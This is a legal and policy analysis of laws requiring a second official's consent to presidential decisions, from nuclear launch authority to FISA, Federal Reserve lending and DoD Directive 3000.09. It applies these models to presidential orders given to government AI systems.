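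The Union of Concerned Scientists is unusual in wanting a second approval for both first use and retaliation. It notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks everyone in the line of succession so a new president can take over within moments, and that the same system could reach two approvers. They would approve or reject the plan the president had chosen, without negotiating. If only one could be reached, that person and the president would decide, and if neither could, the president would decide alone.

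That addresses the worry about an official who is dead or on a plane, but not the worry about one who can be reached and refuses, which Knight-Boyle thinks could leave the country unable to respond to an attack. How serious this is depends on whether the president has to fire before the incoming missiles land. According to Dumbacher, a president can "ride out" an attack and retaliate with the forces that survive, though the country would first absorb a nuclear strike. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants to end the option of launching on warning, as did Blair (2020) in *Loose cannons*. If the government ended it, requiring a second approval for retaliation would have a much smaller downside, but the objection is strong as long as the option remains.

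Requiring a second approval for first use is hardest when an enemy attack seems imminent. Singh concedes that a minor delay would matter if the president needed to strike an enemy who was about to attack. Betts and Waxman exempt orders given under enemy attack, and Knight-Boyle asks who would decide whether such an attack exists. A president who wanted to avoid involving the attorney general could claim that an attack was imminent, and nobody would have much time to check. A workable rule would need to tie the exemption to something outside the president's control, such as a confirmed warning from both satellites and radars, but this would exclude some real emergencies that sensors can't detect.

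Requiring a second approval could also weaken deterrence, even if there were time to get it. The United States has kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, partly to reassure allies that it would defend them against an overwhelming conventional, chemical or biological attack. Singh uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that it might face a nuclear response if it used chemical or biological weapons. Singh argues that this threat would not have been credible if the law had required an express declaration from Congress. An enemy might also attack while Congress was still debating. But American leaders had privately ruled out nuclear use before Baker spoke, so the threat was a bluff even without such a law, and analysts disagree about whether it deterred Iraq.

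The objection is much weaker against approval by two officials inside the executive branch, who could decide quickly and in secret. An adversary would be unwise to risk its survival on the chance that the attorney general would refuse. Singh also notes that China, India, Israel and Pakistan make these decisions more collectively than the United States does. The comparison is imperfect, since India and China have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and don't rely on the threat of first use. Still, these countries' practices make it hard to argue that deterrence always needs one person with unlimited discretion.

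### Who should be able to refuse a president

Knight-Boyle objects on democratic grounds to giving unelected officials what would in practice be a veto over an elected president. The Union of Concerned Scientists can answer that the top three people in the line of succession, the vice president, the speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, all hold elected office. The president could fire a cabinet secretary for disagreeing, but cannot fire any of these three.

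The drawback of that independence is partisanship. Once Democrats take over the House in January, President Trump would probably need a Democratic speaker's consent under this plan. Many people would see that as the best argument for the plan. Others would expect the speaker to refuse for political reasons, or would at least expect foreign governments to believe the speaker would refuse. The speaker also answers directly to the voters of only one district. Of the proposals in the table, this one does the most to prevent a president from choosing the approver, so it also carries the greatest risk of deadlock between rivals.

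Singh warns that under the Betts and Waxman rule, presidents might fill the posts that certify orders with relatives and loyalists who would approve anything. Knight-Boyle doubts that any defense secretary would be much of a check on the president who appointed him, and names Pete Hegseth as a particular concern. Singh thinks the Senate should examine nominees more carefully. If an official did refuse, the president could back down or fire the official, and Singh expects a firing to cause a national crisis. He thinks that prospect would dissuade presidents from all but the most extreme orders. This depends on enough people caring about the firing, which they probably would if the dispute were over a nuclear strike.

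The proposals also face disagreement about how the Constitution divides power over war. The Articles of Confederation let Congress direct military operations, but the framers left that power out of the Constitution. Singh takes this omission as strong evidence that only the president may direct operations. Other scholars, including Saikrishna Prakash, read the Constitution as giving Congress complete power over the military, so it could forbid a first strike. A 2017 Congressional Research Service memorandum found no clear answer. Requiring a subordinate's consent raises a further constitutional question, which the Union of Concerned Scientists avoids by saying that only the administration can make the change, although Congress could endorse it.

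None of the proposals has come close to becoming law. The Senate rejected Fulbright's amendment by 68 votes to 10. A 2017 bill to require a declaration of war had 81 sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate but never reached a vote. Dumbacher reports that few members have signed on to the recent versions, although 61 percent of Americans in one poll were uncomfortable with sole authority. Knight-Boyle, after reviewing the alternatives, suspects that sole authority may be the best system available as long as nuclear weapons exist, and sees this as a reason to eliminate them.

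### From nuclear orders to AI orders

Much of the case against requiring a second approval for nuclear use rests on deterrence and urgency, which don't apply to most orders to a government AI system. If a president orders an AI system to investigate protest organizers, for example, deterrence gives no reason to let the president act alone, because no foreign enemy has to believe that the investigation could happen by morning. The order also isn't a response to an incoming attack that forces a quick decision. In this respect it resembles first use of nuclear weapons in peacetime, where even skeptics of reform mostly agree that there is time to seek a second approval.

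The grid order is more like retaliation. If intruders know that the defensive system waits for two signatures, they have a reason to attack in the middle of the night. But unlike a nuclear strike, cutting off a network is reversible, so a rule could let the president's order take effect at once and lapse unless an approving official confirms it within, say, two hours. This rule would suit orders to isolate equipment better than orders to destroy the intruders' machines, which may be irreversible. Files on the protesters fall between the two, because officials can delete them but can't be sure that no one kept a copy.

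No president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so an attorney general who had to certify such an order could give it full attention. A government AI system may receive thousands of commands a day, and an official who had to certify each one would soon sign without reading. Approval would therefore have to be limited to the most dangerous orders or rely on standing authorizations.

The history of nuclear weapons shows the danger of standing authorizations. In 1956 President Eisenhower gave air defense forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. By 1959 certain commanders could also respond to major attacks with nuclear weapons if they had no time or means to reach him. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in 1961 that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own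 initiative. Standing orders in force from 1957 to 1968 directed a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked, if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States.

President Johnson changed those orders in October 1968, after every adviser at the meeting recommended it. Later presidents withdrew the remaining permissions, apparently finishing in 1992. Better communications and warning systems had made them less necessary, and Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials came to see the risks as greater than the benefits. But an instruction that Johnson's advisers judged too dangerous had stayed in force for more than a decade. If it had had an expiry date, officials would have had to review it sooner. A standing authorization for defending the grid could have one too.

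Secrecy, by contrast, makes a second approver more valuable for AI than for nuclear weapons. The world would know about a nuclear strike within minutes, and the president who ordered it would have to defend it, whereas the targets of the protest order might never learn that the files exist. Singh hopes that a public crisis would deter a president, but that requires the refusal to become public, and an attorney general who refuses a classified order may not be free to explain why. The rule would therefore need to let the official report a refusal, or a dismissal that follows one, to someone outside the executive branch, such as the congressional intelligence committees.

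Kehler's questions, Milley's request for a phone call and Schlesinger's reported instruction all depended on officers between the president and the nuclear weapons who could pause to ask what was going on. If an AI system accepts commands directly from the president's account, the approving official might be the only other person who sees the order before the system carries it out.

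## Laws that already require one official's consent to another's decision

Congress has often made one official's decision depend on another's consent. Most of these clauses deal with emergency loans, surveillance or military aid, and they restrain agencies and cabinet secretaries more directly than they restrain the president. A 1940 law came much closer to what the protest order would need, because it let a naval officer block something the president badly wanted to do.

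### Emergency money

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve, the central bank, lend well beyond its usual borrowers in "unusual and exigent circumstances". At least five members of its seven-seat board must normally vote for a lending program. Since 2010 the board has also needed the Treasury secretary's approval before it opens one. The law sets no test for the secretary, who can refuse for any reason. The board must report to Congress within seven days of authorizing aid.

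Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin used this power in November 2020, when he declined to extend several of the Federal Reserve's pandemic lending programs past the end of the year. The Fed said publicly that it would have preferred to keep them all, but it let them close. By statute, the president can remove members of the Fed's board only for cause, but he could dismiss Mnuchin for any reason. An approval rule for a government AI system would need the opposite arrangement, in which the president gives the order and the person who must consent is hard to dismiss.

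Congress also let the board act when some members can't be reached. If a loan can't wait, the available members, as few as two, can approve it unanimously. They must find that every effort to contact the others has failed, and they must explain their reasons in writing to the absent members and to Congress. The loan must be repayable on demand. A rule for the grid order could similarly let the officials who can be reached decide, as long as engineers can reverse what the system does.

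The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000, must normally handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, even if larger depositors lose money. The systemic-risk exception, 12 U.S.C. 1823(c)(4)(G), lets it spend more. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) lists the steps. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's must recommend the exception in writing. The Treasury secretary, in consultation with the president, then determines whether the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and whether the FDIC's plan would reduce that harm. The secretary must document the decision and notify the responsible congressional committees within three days.

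The secretary can decide only after the boards have made their recommendation, according to the FDIC's account of the exception. A president can therefore press the secretary to say yes or no, but can't start the process without both boards. If either board or the secretary refuses, the FDIC must use the cheapest method.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023. By Sunday evening, the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards had voted unanimously for the systemic risk exception, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had approved it after consulting President Biden, and the FDIC had guaranteed every deposit there and at Signature Bank, which regulators closed that Sunday. The FDIC estimates that the guarantee cost $16.7 billion, which it has to recover from other banks. A weekend would be fast enough to approve the protest order but far too slow for the grid order.

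Officials have invoked the exception six times, five of them in the 2008–2009 financial crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service, they used it then for two programs open to healthy banks, although Congress had clearly intended it for failing ones. Congress barred that use in 2010. Skinner (2025), in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, argues that the agencies again exceeded what Congress wanted in 2023, because the guarantee and a new Federal Reserve lending program together protected deposits across the banking system. The guarantee may also have stopped a run that would have destroyed more banks. But everyone whose consent the law required was responding to the same crisis, and they had to make a finding about economic harm, which gave none of them a particular reason to ask whether Congress had allowed so broad a rescue. An approval rule for AI could avoid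 this problem by requiring one official to answer a separate question, such as whether the order is lawful.

Congress has varied the formula in later laws. Under the U.S. Code, a broad guarantee of bank debt now needs two-thirds votes by both boards, the Treasury secretary's written consent and a joint resolution of Congress. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* requires similar votes before the secretary can put a failing financial company into receivership. If the company objects, a federal judge has 24 hours to review the decision, and the receivership goes ahead if the judge hasn't ruled by then. A similar deadline, in minutes rather than hours, would suit the grid order, but for the protest order a missed deadline should count as refusal.

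### Two signatures for surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence jointly authorize, for up to a year, the collection of messages from foreigners believed to be abroad. If either refuses to sign, the government has no authorization. The two officials must certify in writing and under oath that foreign intelligence is a significant purpose of the collection and that procedures exist to protect Americans. A special court reviews the certification. If both officials find that waiting would lose important intelligence, collection can begin at once, and they have seven days to file the papers.

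The two officials approve categories of intelligence, and analysts then choose the targets, who have recently numbered more than 200,000 a year. The joint certification is therefore a standing authorization, and the officials see almost none of the individual decisions it permits.

The collection also picks up messages from Americans who are in touch with the targets, and the FBI can search them. According to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), FBI analysts improperly searched for information related to the 2020 racial justice protests and the Capitol riot. Since 2024 the law has required sign-offs, written justifications and records for such searches. In March 2026 the court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without these steps, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling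 on Warrantless Surveillance*. The ruling was still secret in late October, so the details come from press reports and senators' letters. If those reports are right, analysts could skip the approval step without anyone overruling or dismissing an approving official. The same could happen in an AI system that offers several ways to query the same records.

The program also ran into trouble over who would hold one of the two offices. After Tulsi Gabbard resigned as director of national intelligence in May 2026, President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director. Pulte ran the housing finance agency, had no known national security experience, and had used his post to promote mortgage-fraud investigations of people Trump saw as adversaries. Congress was negotiating an extension of section 702 at the time, and the House Intelligence Committee's top Democrat said the parties had been "on the cusp"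 of a deal until Trump picked Pulte (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026, *FISA*). Nearly all House Democrats and 19 Republicans then voted against a short extension, which failed 198 to 218, and the law lapsed on June 12.

Republicans argued that the appointment and the surveillance power were separate issues. They had a point about the signature, because the court had approved another year of collection in March and Pulte probably had no new certification to sign before the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton on July 28. But the director also oversees how the agencies use the program, and Democrats did not trust Pulte with that. They had leverage only because the power was about to expire. If Congress authorized a government AI system for a fixed period, it would have similar leverage when a president put an unsuitable acting official in an approving post.

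Collection under Section 702 continues for now because a court certification already in force outlasts the statute, as Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* explains. The current certification runs until March 17, 2027. Congress had still not renewed the law in late November, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* A bill the House passed in April would require FBI attorneys, instead of supervisors, to approve searches for Americans' information.

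### The ambassador's consent

Under 10 U.S.C. 127e, the defense secretary may fund foreign forces and individuals who help American special operations troops fight terrorism, but only "with the concurrence of the relevant Chief of Mission", meaning the ambassador or whoever is temporarily in charge of the embassy. The law doesn't require the ambassador to make any finding or use any particular form. An ambassador can therefore refuse because an operation looks unlawful or because it would anger the host government, a reaction that an official in Washington might not foresee.

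The secretary can't lawfully spend the money without the ambassador's consent. A serious dispute would probably go to the secretaries of state and defense and then to the president, who could recall the ambassador or tell him to agree. The programs are classified, so outsiders can't tell how often ambassadors have refused.

The clause also covers only one way of supporting foreign fighters. A president could instead order the CIA to take covert action, and that requires a written presidential finding and reports to Congress but no ambassador's concurrence. An approval rule that covered one government AI system would leave a similar gap if the president could send the protest order to a different one.

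### Fifty destroyers

In May 1940, as Germany overran France, Prime Minister Winston Churchill asked President Franklin Roosevelt for forty or fifty old American destroyers. Roosevelt replied that he would need permission from Congress. In June the Navy tried to let Britain have motor torpedo boats that an American company was building. Senator David Walsh, who chaired the Naval Affairs Committee and wanted to keep the country out of the war, was furious. Attorney General Robert Jackson advised that a 1917 law forbade the transfer, and Roosevelt called it off.

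In section 14(a) of an act of June 28, 1940, Congress barred the government from disposing of any military ship, weapon or equipment unless a service chief first certified that it was "not essential to the defense of the United States". Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, had to certify naval material, and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, had to certify the Army's. President Roosevelt had appointed both men and could replace them.

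Admiral Stark could not easily sign the certificate Roosevelt needed, because he had recently defended the old destroyers before Congress as ships worth keeping. In July Roosevelt himself doubted that he could legally transfer them without new legislation. For several weeks, while Britain was under air attack, he held back from a transfer he wanted to make, partly because he needed Stark's certificate.

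Britain then offered sites for naval and air bases in Newfoundland, Bermuda, the Caribbean and British Guiana, on 99-year leases, in exchange for the destroyers. Stark had been unwilling to certify that the Navy could do without the ships, but he could accept that the country would be safer with the bases than with fifty aging destroyers. Jackson's opinion of August 27 gave this reasoning a legal basis. He interpreted "essential" to mean essential to the defense of the country as a whole, which allowed Stark to count what the United States would receive. Jackson wrote that Stark "may, and should" certify the ships if he judged that the exchange would strengthen the country's total defense. Stark certified them, and Roosevelt told Congress about the agreement on September 3, after the two governments had concluded it.

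Jackson, the president's lawyer, arguably reinterpreted the test so that Stark, the president's admiral, could meet it. Jackson also doubted that Congress could constitutionally make the commander in chief depend on a subordinate's authorization, although he left that question open. But he didn't approve everything Roosevelt wanted, since he again advised against sending the torpedo boats, and he left the military judgment to Stark. The certificate also got the United States a much better bargain than a gift or a cheap sale would have. The clause worked as a check on the terms of the transfer, but it failed to keep the transfer in the hands of Congress, as Walsh had wanted.

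Marshall applied the same clause less creditably. Later in 1940 he released B-17 bombers to Britain on the ground that seeing how they performed in combat would help American defense. He told his biographer that he had been a little ashamed of straining to get around Congress, though the tests turned out to be useful.

In March 1941, Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let the president send Britain equipment from existing stocks after consulting the service chiefs. The act replaced a requirement, less than nine months old, that the chiefs consent.

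The wording of the finding mattered a great deal in 1940. If an attorney general could approve the protest order by finding it "necessary for national security", a lawyer could stretch that phrase as Jackson stretched "essential". It would be harder to stretch a requirement to identify evidence of a specific crime by each person on whom the system opens a file.

### Three approvals for autonomous weapons

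The closest existing rule for AI is Directive 3000.09, an internal Defense Department policy on weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the current version dates from January 2023.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins. Three officials must approve the weapon again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgment over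 the use of force, that testing shows the weapon to be reliable, and that lawyers have found it lawful. The directive also requires anyone who authorizes or operates such a weapon to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

If one of the three refuses, the weapon can't go forward unless the deputy secretary waives the review, all of which except the legal review can be waived "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, so either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or some had received waivers. The department disclosed no more after the 2023 revision, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). So there is no public evidence on whether any of the three officials has ever refused a weapon.

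Even if the three officials use their power firmly, it wouldn't apply to either imagined order. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't cover a system that defends the grid, and software that compiles files on protesters isn't a weapon. The three officials also approve a type of weapon, so they have no say when a commander later orders its use.

The directive's future is uncertain. In a national security memorandum of June 5, 2026, Trump ordered the department to update it, with a deadline in early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to express concern about a rapid revision. Gallego (2026) asked what the department would do to limit the risks if it shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgment. In mid-August the department's official list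 of directives, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version without changes. (The department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

A defense secretary can rewrite or rescind the directive without the consent of Congress or of the three officials. The 1973 charter of the Watergate special prosecutor, a Justice Department regulation, likewise bound officials only while it stayed in force. Internal rules can also change without the public noticing. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision AI initiating actions while humans monitor it, and the public learned of the change only when reporters reviewed the document for Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

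Congress has mostly required notice. A provision in the defense act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to report changes to the directive within 30 days. The act for fiscal year 2026 covers waivers, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Congressional legislative text on waivers gives the secretary 30 days after issuing one to report the reason for it, the weapon and the expected duration. But if a secretary abolished the review, no waiver would be needed and this reporting requirement would not apply.

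### Cabinet members against a president

The 25th Amendment to the Constitution, ratified in 1967, lets officials whom the president can dismiss act against him. Under section 4, the vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments can declare in writing to the leaders of Congress that the president is unable to do the job. The vice president immediately becomes acting president. If the president disputes the declaration and the same officials repeat it within four days, he returns to power unless two-thirds of each chamber of Congress votes against him within 21 days.

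There are fifteen departments, so eight secretaries must sign. A president who heard of the plan could try to dismiss enough of them before they signed, and scholars disagree about whether acting secretaries would count. But the president can't dismiss the vice president, and he loses the power to dismiss the secretaries once the declaration reaches Congress. The vice president and secretaries also act together and can prepare in private, whereas an attorney general who refuses to approve the protest order faces the president alone.

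Nobody has invoked section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, the House urged Vice President Mike Pence to use it, and he declined. Two cabinet secretaries who might have signed, Elaine Chao and Betsy DeVos, had already resigned over the attack. The procedure is also meant for a president who is unable to serve, and a president who gives the protest order may be able to.

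The Twenty-fifth Amendment lets Congress choose another body to replace the cabinet in deciding, with the vice president, whether the president is unable to serve. Congress has never done so, but such a body could consist of people whom the president can't dismiss.

The table lists the main clauses, including two that are no longer fully in force.

| Clause | Who decides | Who else must agree | Finding | After a refusal |
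|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Act, section 13(3) | Normally at least five members of the Federal Reserve's board | The Treasury secretary, beforehand | Unusual and exigent circumstances | No lending program, unless a new secretary agrees |
| Systemic-risk exception | The Treasury secretary, consulting the president | Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and of the Federal Reserve's, beforehand | The cheapest method would do serious economic harm, and the plan would reduce it | The FDIC uses the cheapest method |
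| FISA section 702 (lapsed June 2026; existing certification runs to March 2027) | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence, jointly | Each needs the other | Foreign intelligence is a significant purpose, and protective procedures exist | No authorization, unless a successor signs |
| 10 U.S.C. 127e | The defense secretary | The ambassador or acting head of the embassy | None stated | No spending under this law |
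| Act of June 28, 1940, section 14(a) (historical) | The president | The chief of naval operations or the Army chief of staff | The material is not essential to defense | No transfer |
| Directive 3000.09 | The military organization seeking the weapon | Three senior defense officials, before development and again before fielding | Human judgment, reliability and legality | The weapon stops, unless the deputy secretary waives the review |
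| 25th Amendment, section 4 | The vice president and a majority of the cabinet | Two-thirds of both chambers, if the president objects | The president is unable to serve | The president keeps or regains power |

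## Whether Congress may make a president's order depend on a subordinate's consent

The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether Congress can make a president wait for a subordinate's consent, a question Attorney General Robert Jackson left open in 1940. Most laws that require an official's concurrence avoid the question because they make one subordinate wait for another. A rule requiring the attorney general's consent to the protest order would raise it, because the president would have to wait.

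Congress's power to require a subordinate's consent to a president's order depends partly on whether a president who can dismiss the subordinate can also do the subordinate's job. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court confirmed that a president can dismiss almost any senior official who refuses him. Lawyers still disagree about whether he can instead give the official's consent himself.

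### Duties that belong to a named officer

In the 1830s the mail contractors Stockton and Stokes claimed that the Post Office owed them money. Congress passed a law requiring the solicitor of the Treasury to calculate the debt and the postmaster general to credit it to them. Postmaster General Amos Kendall, a confidant of President Andrew Jackson, thought the solicitor's figure too high and held back about $39,000. The contractors sued.

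Kendall's side argued that he answered only to the president, who has the constitutional duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring him to credit the rest. The justices held that Congress may give an executive officer a duty, and that the officer must then follow the law rather than the president's directions. They added that the president's duty to see that laws are executed doesn't include a power to forbid their execution.

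Kendall's task was unusually simple because he only had to enter a sum that someone else had calculated, which took no judgment. Courts order officials to do tasks like that far more readily than they tell them how to use their discretion. An attorney general deciding whether there is evidence of a crime is exercising judgment. So the case supports Congress's power to choose who acts, but it doesn't show that a president must keep out of a decision like the attorney general's.

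Courts have sometimes strictly enforced Congress's choice of officer. Federal wiretap law lets the attorney general, or an assistant attorney general he specially designates, authorize an application to a judge. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court threw out wiretap evidence in a criminal case because the attorney general's executive assistant had approved the application instead. The case concerned delegation to an aide, and no president was involved.

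### Dismissing the officer

President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, although an 1876 law required its consent. Myers sued for his pay and lost. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that the Constitution gives presidents the power to dismiss executive officers, and that Congress could not require them to get the Senate's consent.

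Taft took a very broad view of the president's power to dismiss officers, but he treated the power to overrule them as a separate and harder question. He wrote that Congress might commit some duties so specifically to one officer's discretion that it would be doubtful whether the president could overrule that officer in a particular case. If the officer decides individual claims after a hearing, Taft thought the president could not properly interfere, though he could dismiss the officer afterward for deciding badly. On this view, the president could fire an attorney general for refusing to consent to the protest order, but the refusal would stand until a successor reversed it.

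### Whether the president can do the officer's job

In 1823 President James Monroe asked Attorney General William Wirt whether he could revise a claim that the Treasury's accounting officers had settled. Wirt told him no. If a law requires a particular officer to perform a duty, Wirt wrote, nobody else can lawfully perform it. Instead of seeing that the laws were executed, a president who did so "would be violating them himself". The president's part was to make sure the officers did their work honestly.

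President Thomas Jefferson took a similar view in 1808. He wrote in a letter that he had no right to interfere with the comptroller of the Treasury, who would no more take a direction from him than a Supreme Court judge would. Justice Sonia Sotomayor cites the letter in her *Slaughter* dissent.

Later attorneys general interpreted the president's power over subordinates more broadly. In 1831 Roger Taney advised Andrew Jackson that he could tell a federal prosecutor to drop a case over jewels stolen from the Princess of Orange. Taney reasoned that the president would only be directing the use of a power the prosecutor already had, so the decision would formally remain the prosecutor's. Caleb Cushing went much further in 1855 and wrote that no department head could lawfully perform an official act against the president's will.

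Modern scholars are similarly divided. Elena Kagan, who had worked in the Clinton White House and later became a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that when Congress gives a department head a power, courts should usually presume that the president may direct its use. The presumption is based on what Congress probably intends, so Congress can override it with a clear statute. Kevin Stack, a law professor, replied in *The President's Statutory Powers to Administer the Laws* (2006) that Congress names the president when it wants him to have a power. Stack thinks a statute that names only the department head gives the president no authority to dictate the decision.

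Some statutes name both the president and a subordinate. One clause of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the president, "through the Attorney General", authorize certain surveillance without a court order, but requires the attorney general to certify in writing and under oath that the legal conditions exist. It's hard to read that clause as letting a president sign the certificate himself.

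Steven Calabresi and Saikrishna Prakash argued in 1994 that the Constitution entitles the president to execute any federal law personally, whichever officer the statute names. On their view, the president could open the files on the protest organizers, and the attorney general's consent would be only advisory. Kagan's and Stack's positions are closer to each other in practice, because under both the attorney general still has to sign. Under Kagan's presumption, the president could lawfully order the attorney general to approve opening the files, while under Stack's reading he could only threaten to dismiss him.

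### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer-protection law. By statute, its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and a president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without alleging any of these. He told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court had upheld this protection for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), and lower courts ruled for Slaughter on that basis.

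On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the protection violates the separation of powers and overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president. Because other officers who use that power are using his, he must be able to dismiss them so that voters can hold him responsible for what they do. Roberts relied heavily on the First Congress, which created the first departments in 1789 on the assumption that the president could remove their heads. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and Roberts classed all of this as executive work.

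The decision is about dismissal, but some of the history Roberts cites could be used against an approval rule. After independence, almost every state had a governor who could act only with his council's consent, and Roberts wrote that the framers deliberately rejected that model. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that subjecting the president to the "control and co-operation of others" would destroy the unity of the executive. An attorney general whose consent the president needs looks much like such a council. Defenders of the rule could answer that the state councils had a say in nearly everything a governor did, whereas the rule would cover only a few dangerous uses of a system that Congress pays for.

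Roberts also quoted Charles Pinckney, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention, who objected that an able council would thwart the president and that with a weak one "he will shelter himself under their sanction". Pinckney's worry about a weak council applies in practice to any approval rule. A compliant attorney general who signs the protest order gives the president a legal endorsement he wouldn't have had acting alone.

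Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. She wrote that the First Congress debated whether the Senate had to consent to dismissals but never decided whether Congress could limit the grounds for them. Congress had protected members of such commissions since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this. She also argued that at-will removal makes officials subservient, so Congress wanted to protect some of them.

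The majority did not say whether its ruling applies to inferior officers, who hold some executive authority but work under a more senior officer. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of certain inferior officers, in decisions almost a century apart. Sotomayor doubted that the Court would continue to allow such restrictions. The majority's reasoning depends on an unbroken chain from the lowest officers up to the president, and the government's lawyer did not deny at argument that this logic extends to inferior officers. An approval rule that relied on a senior Justice Department lawyer with removal protection would rest on older precedents that the Court may soon reconsider.

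The majority opinion does not decide whether a president may do an officer's statutory job himself. It mentions *Kendall* only in a footnote about local judges in Washington, and Roberts did not respond to Jefferson's letter about the comptroller. Both sides can draw on the opinion. Roberts wrote that these officers "exercise the President's power, not their own", and someone who shares Calabresi and Prakash's view would ask why a president can't use his own power directly. But Roberts also treated dismissal as what keeps officers accountable, and Trump would have had much less reason to fire the FTC's commissioners if he could have cast their votes himself.

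Roberts ended his discussion of the FTC by citing the page of *Myers* on the president's "general administrative control". On the same page, Taft expressed doubt about whether a president may overrule an officer to whom Congress has specifically committed a decision, and the Court left that doubt unresolved. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring, wrote that the president can now "effectively exercise" all the powers of these agencies. He probably meant control through people the president can replace, and he didn't claim that the president could act in their place.

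Roberts wrote in a footnote to his opinion that when the Court finds a protection against removal unconstitutional, it has usually struck down only that protection and left the rest of the statute in force. So if Congress gave an approving official a fixed term and the Court struck down the term, the approval requirement would probably survive, but the president could dismiss the official at will.

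### Why Federal Reserve governors are different

On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump in a second dismissal case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Trump tried in August 2025 to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over alleged mortgage fraud before she took office. The allegations came from Bill Pulte, the housing official whom Trump later chose as acting director of national intelligence. Cook denied that Trump had legal cause to remove her and sued to stay in her post.

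By five votes to four, the Court upheld the law that lets presidents remove governors only for cause. It held that a governor must get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that judges may keep her in office while the case continues. Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which managed the currency in the early republic without full presidential control. The Court did not decide whether Trump had good cause to fire Cook, and the lower courts still have to find the facts.

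The administration had not argued that the protection was unconstitutional. Justice Clarence Thomas raised the point in a dissent, and the majority answered it to avoid leaving the Federal Reserve's status in doubt. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, also dissenting, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter* and thought the question deserved more than a few paragraphs.

An official who approves orders to a government AI system would have trouble claiming the same exception. The Congressional Research Service expects later cases to look for founding-era examples of independence, and no early office did anything much like approving surveillance by machine. Someone might point to the Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress created in 1790 to manage the national debt. The vice president and the chief justice sat on it, and the president could not dismiss either from his main job. Roberts answered in *Slaughter*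 that a president could still have removed them from the commission, though Sotomayor pointed out that there is no evidence that any president did. If Roberts is right, a president could also take away an approving role that Congress had assigned to the vice president, even though he can't remove the vice president from office.

### The executive branch's objections

Presidents of both parties have objected to laws that make them wait for a subordinate or keep them from supervising one. Some objections come from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose legal opinions other agencies treat as binding. Presidents make others in signing statements, issued when they sign a bill.

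In 1987 Congress told the director of the Centers for Disease Control to mail out a pamphlet on AIDS without clearing its contents with any other official. The Office of Legal Counsel advised in 1988 that Congress could not bar the president from supervising the director. By that reasoning, a clause forbidding the president to instruct the attorney general about the protest files would also be unconstitutional, even if the attorney general kept the final signature.

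In March 2009, President Obama objected to a condition closer to the approval rule. A spending law he had just signed barred the use of certain funds to put American troops under foreign command in United Nations peacekeeping missions unless his military advisers had recommended it. He objected that the law made his authority as commander in chief depend on his subordinates' recommendations. He said he would apply it consistently with his constitutional responsibilities, which left open whether he would obey it.

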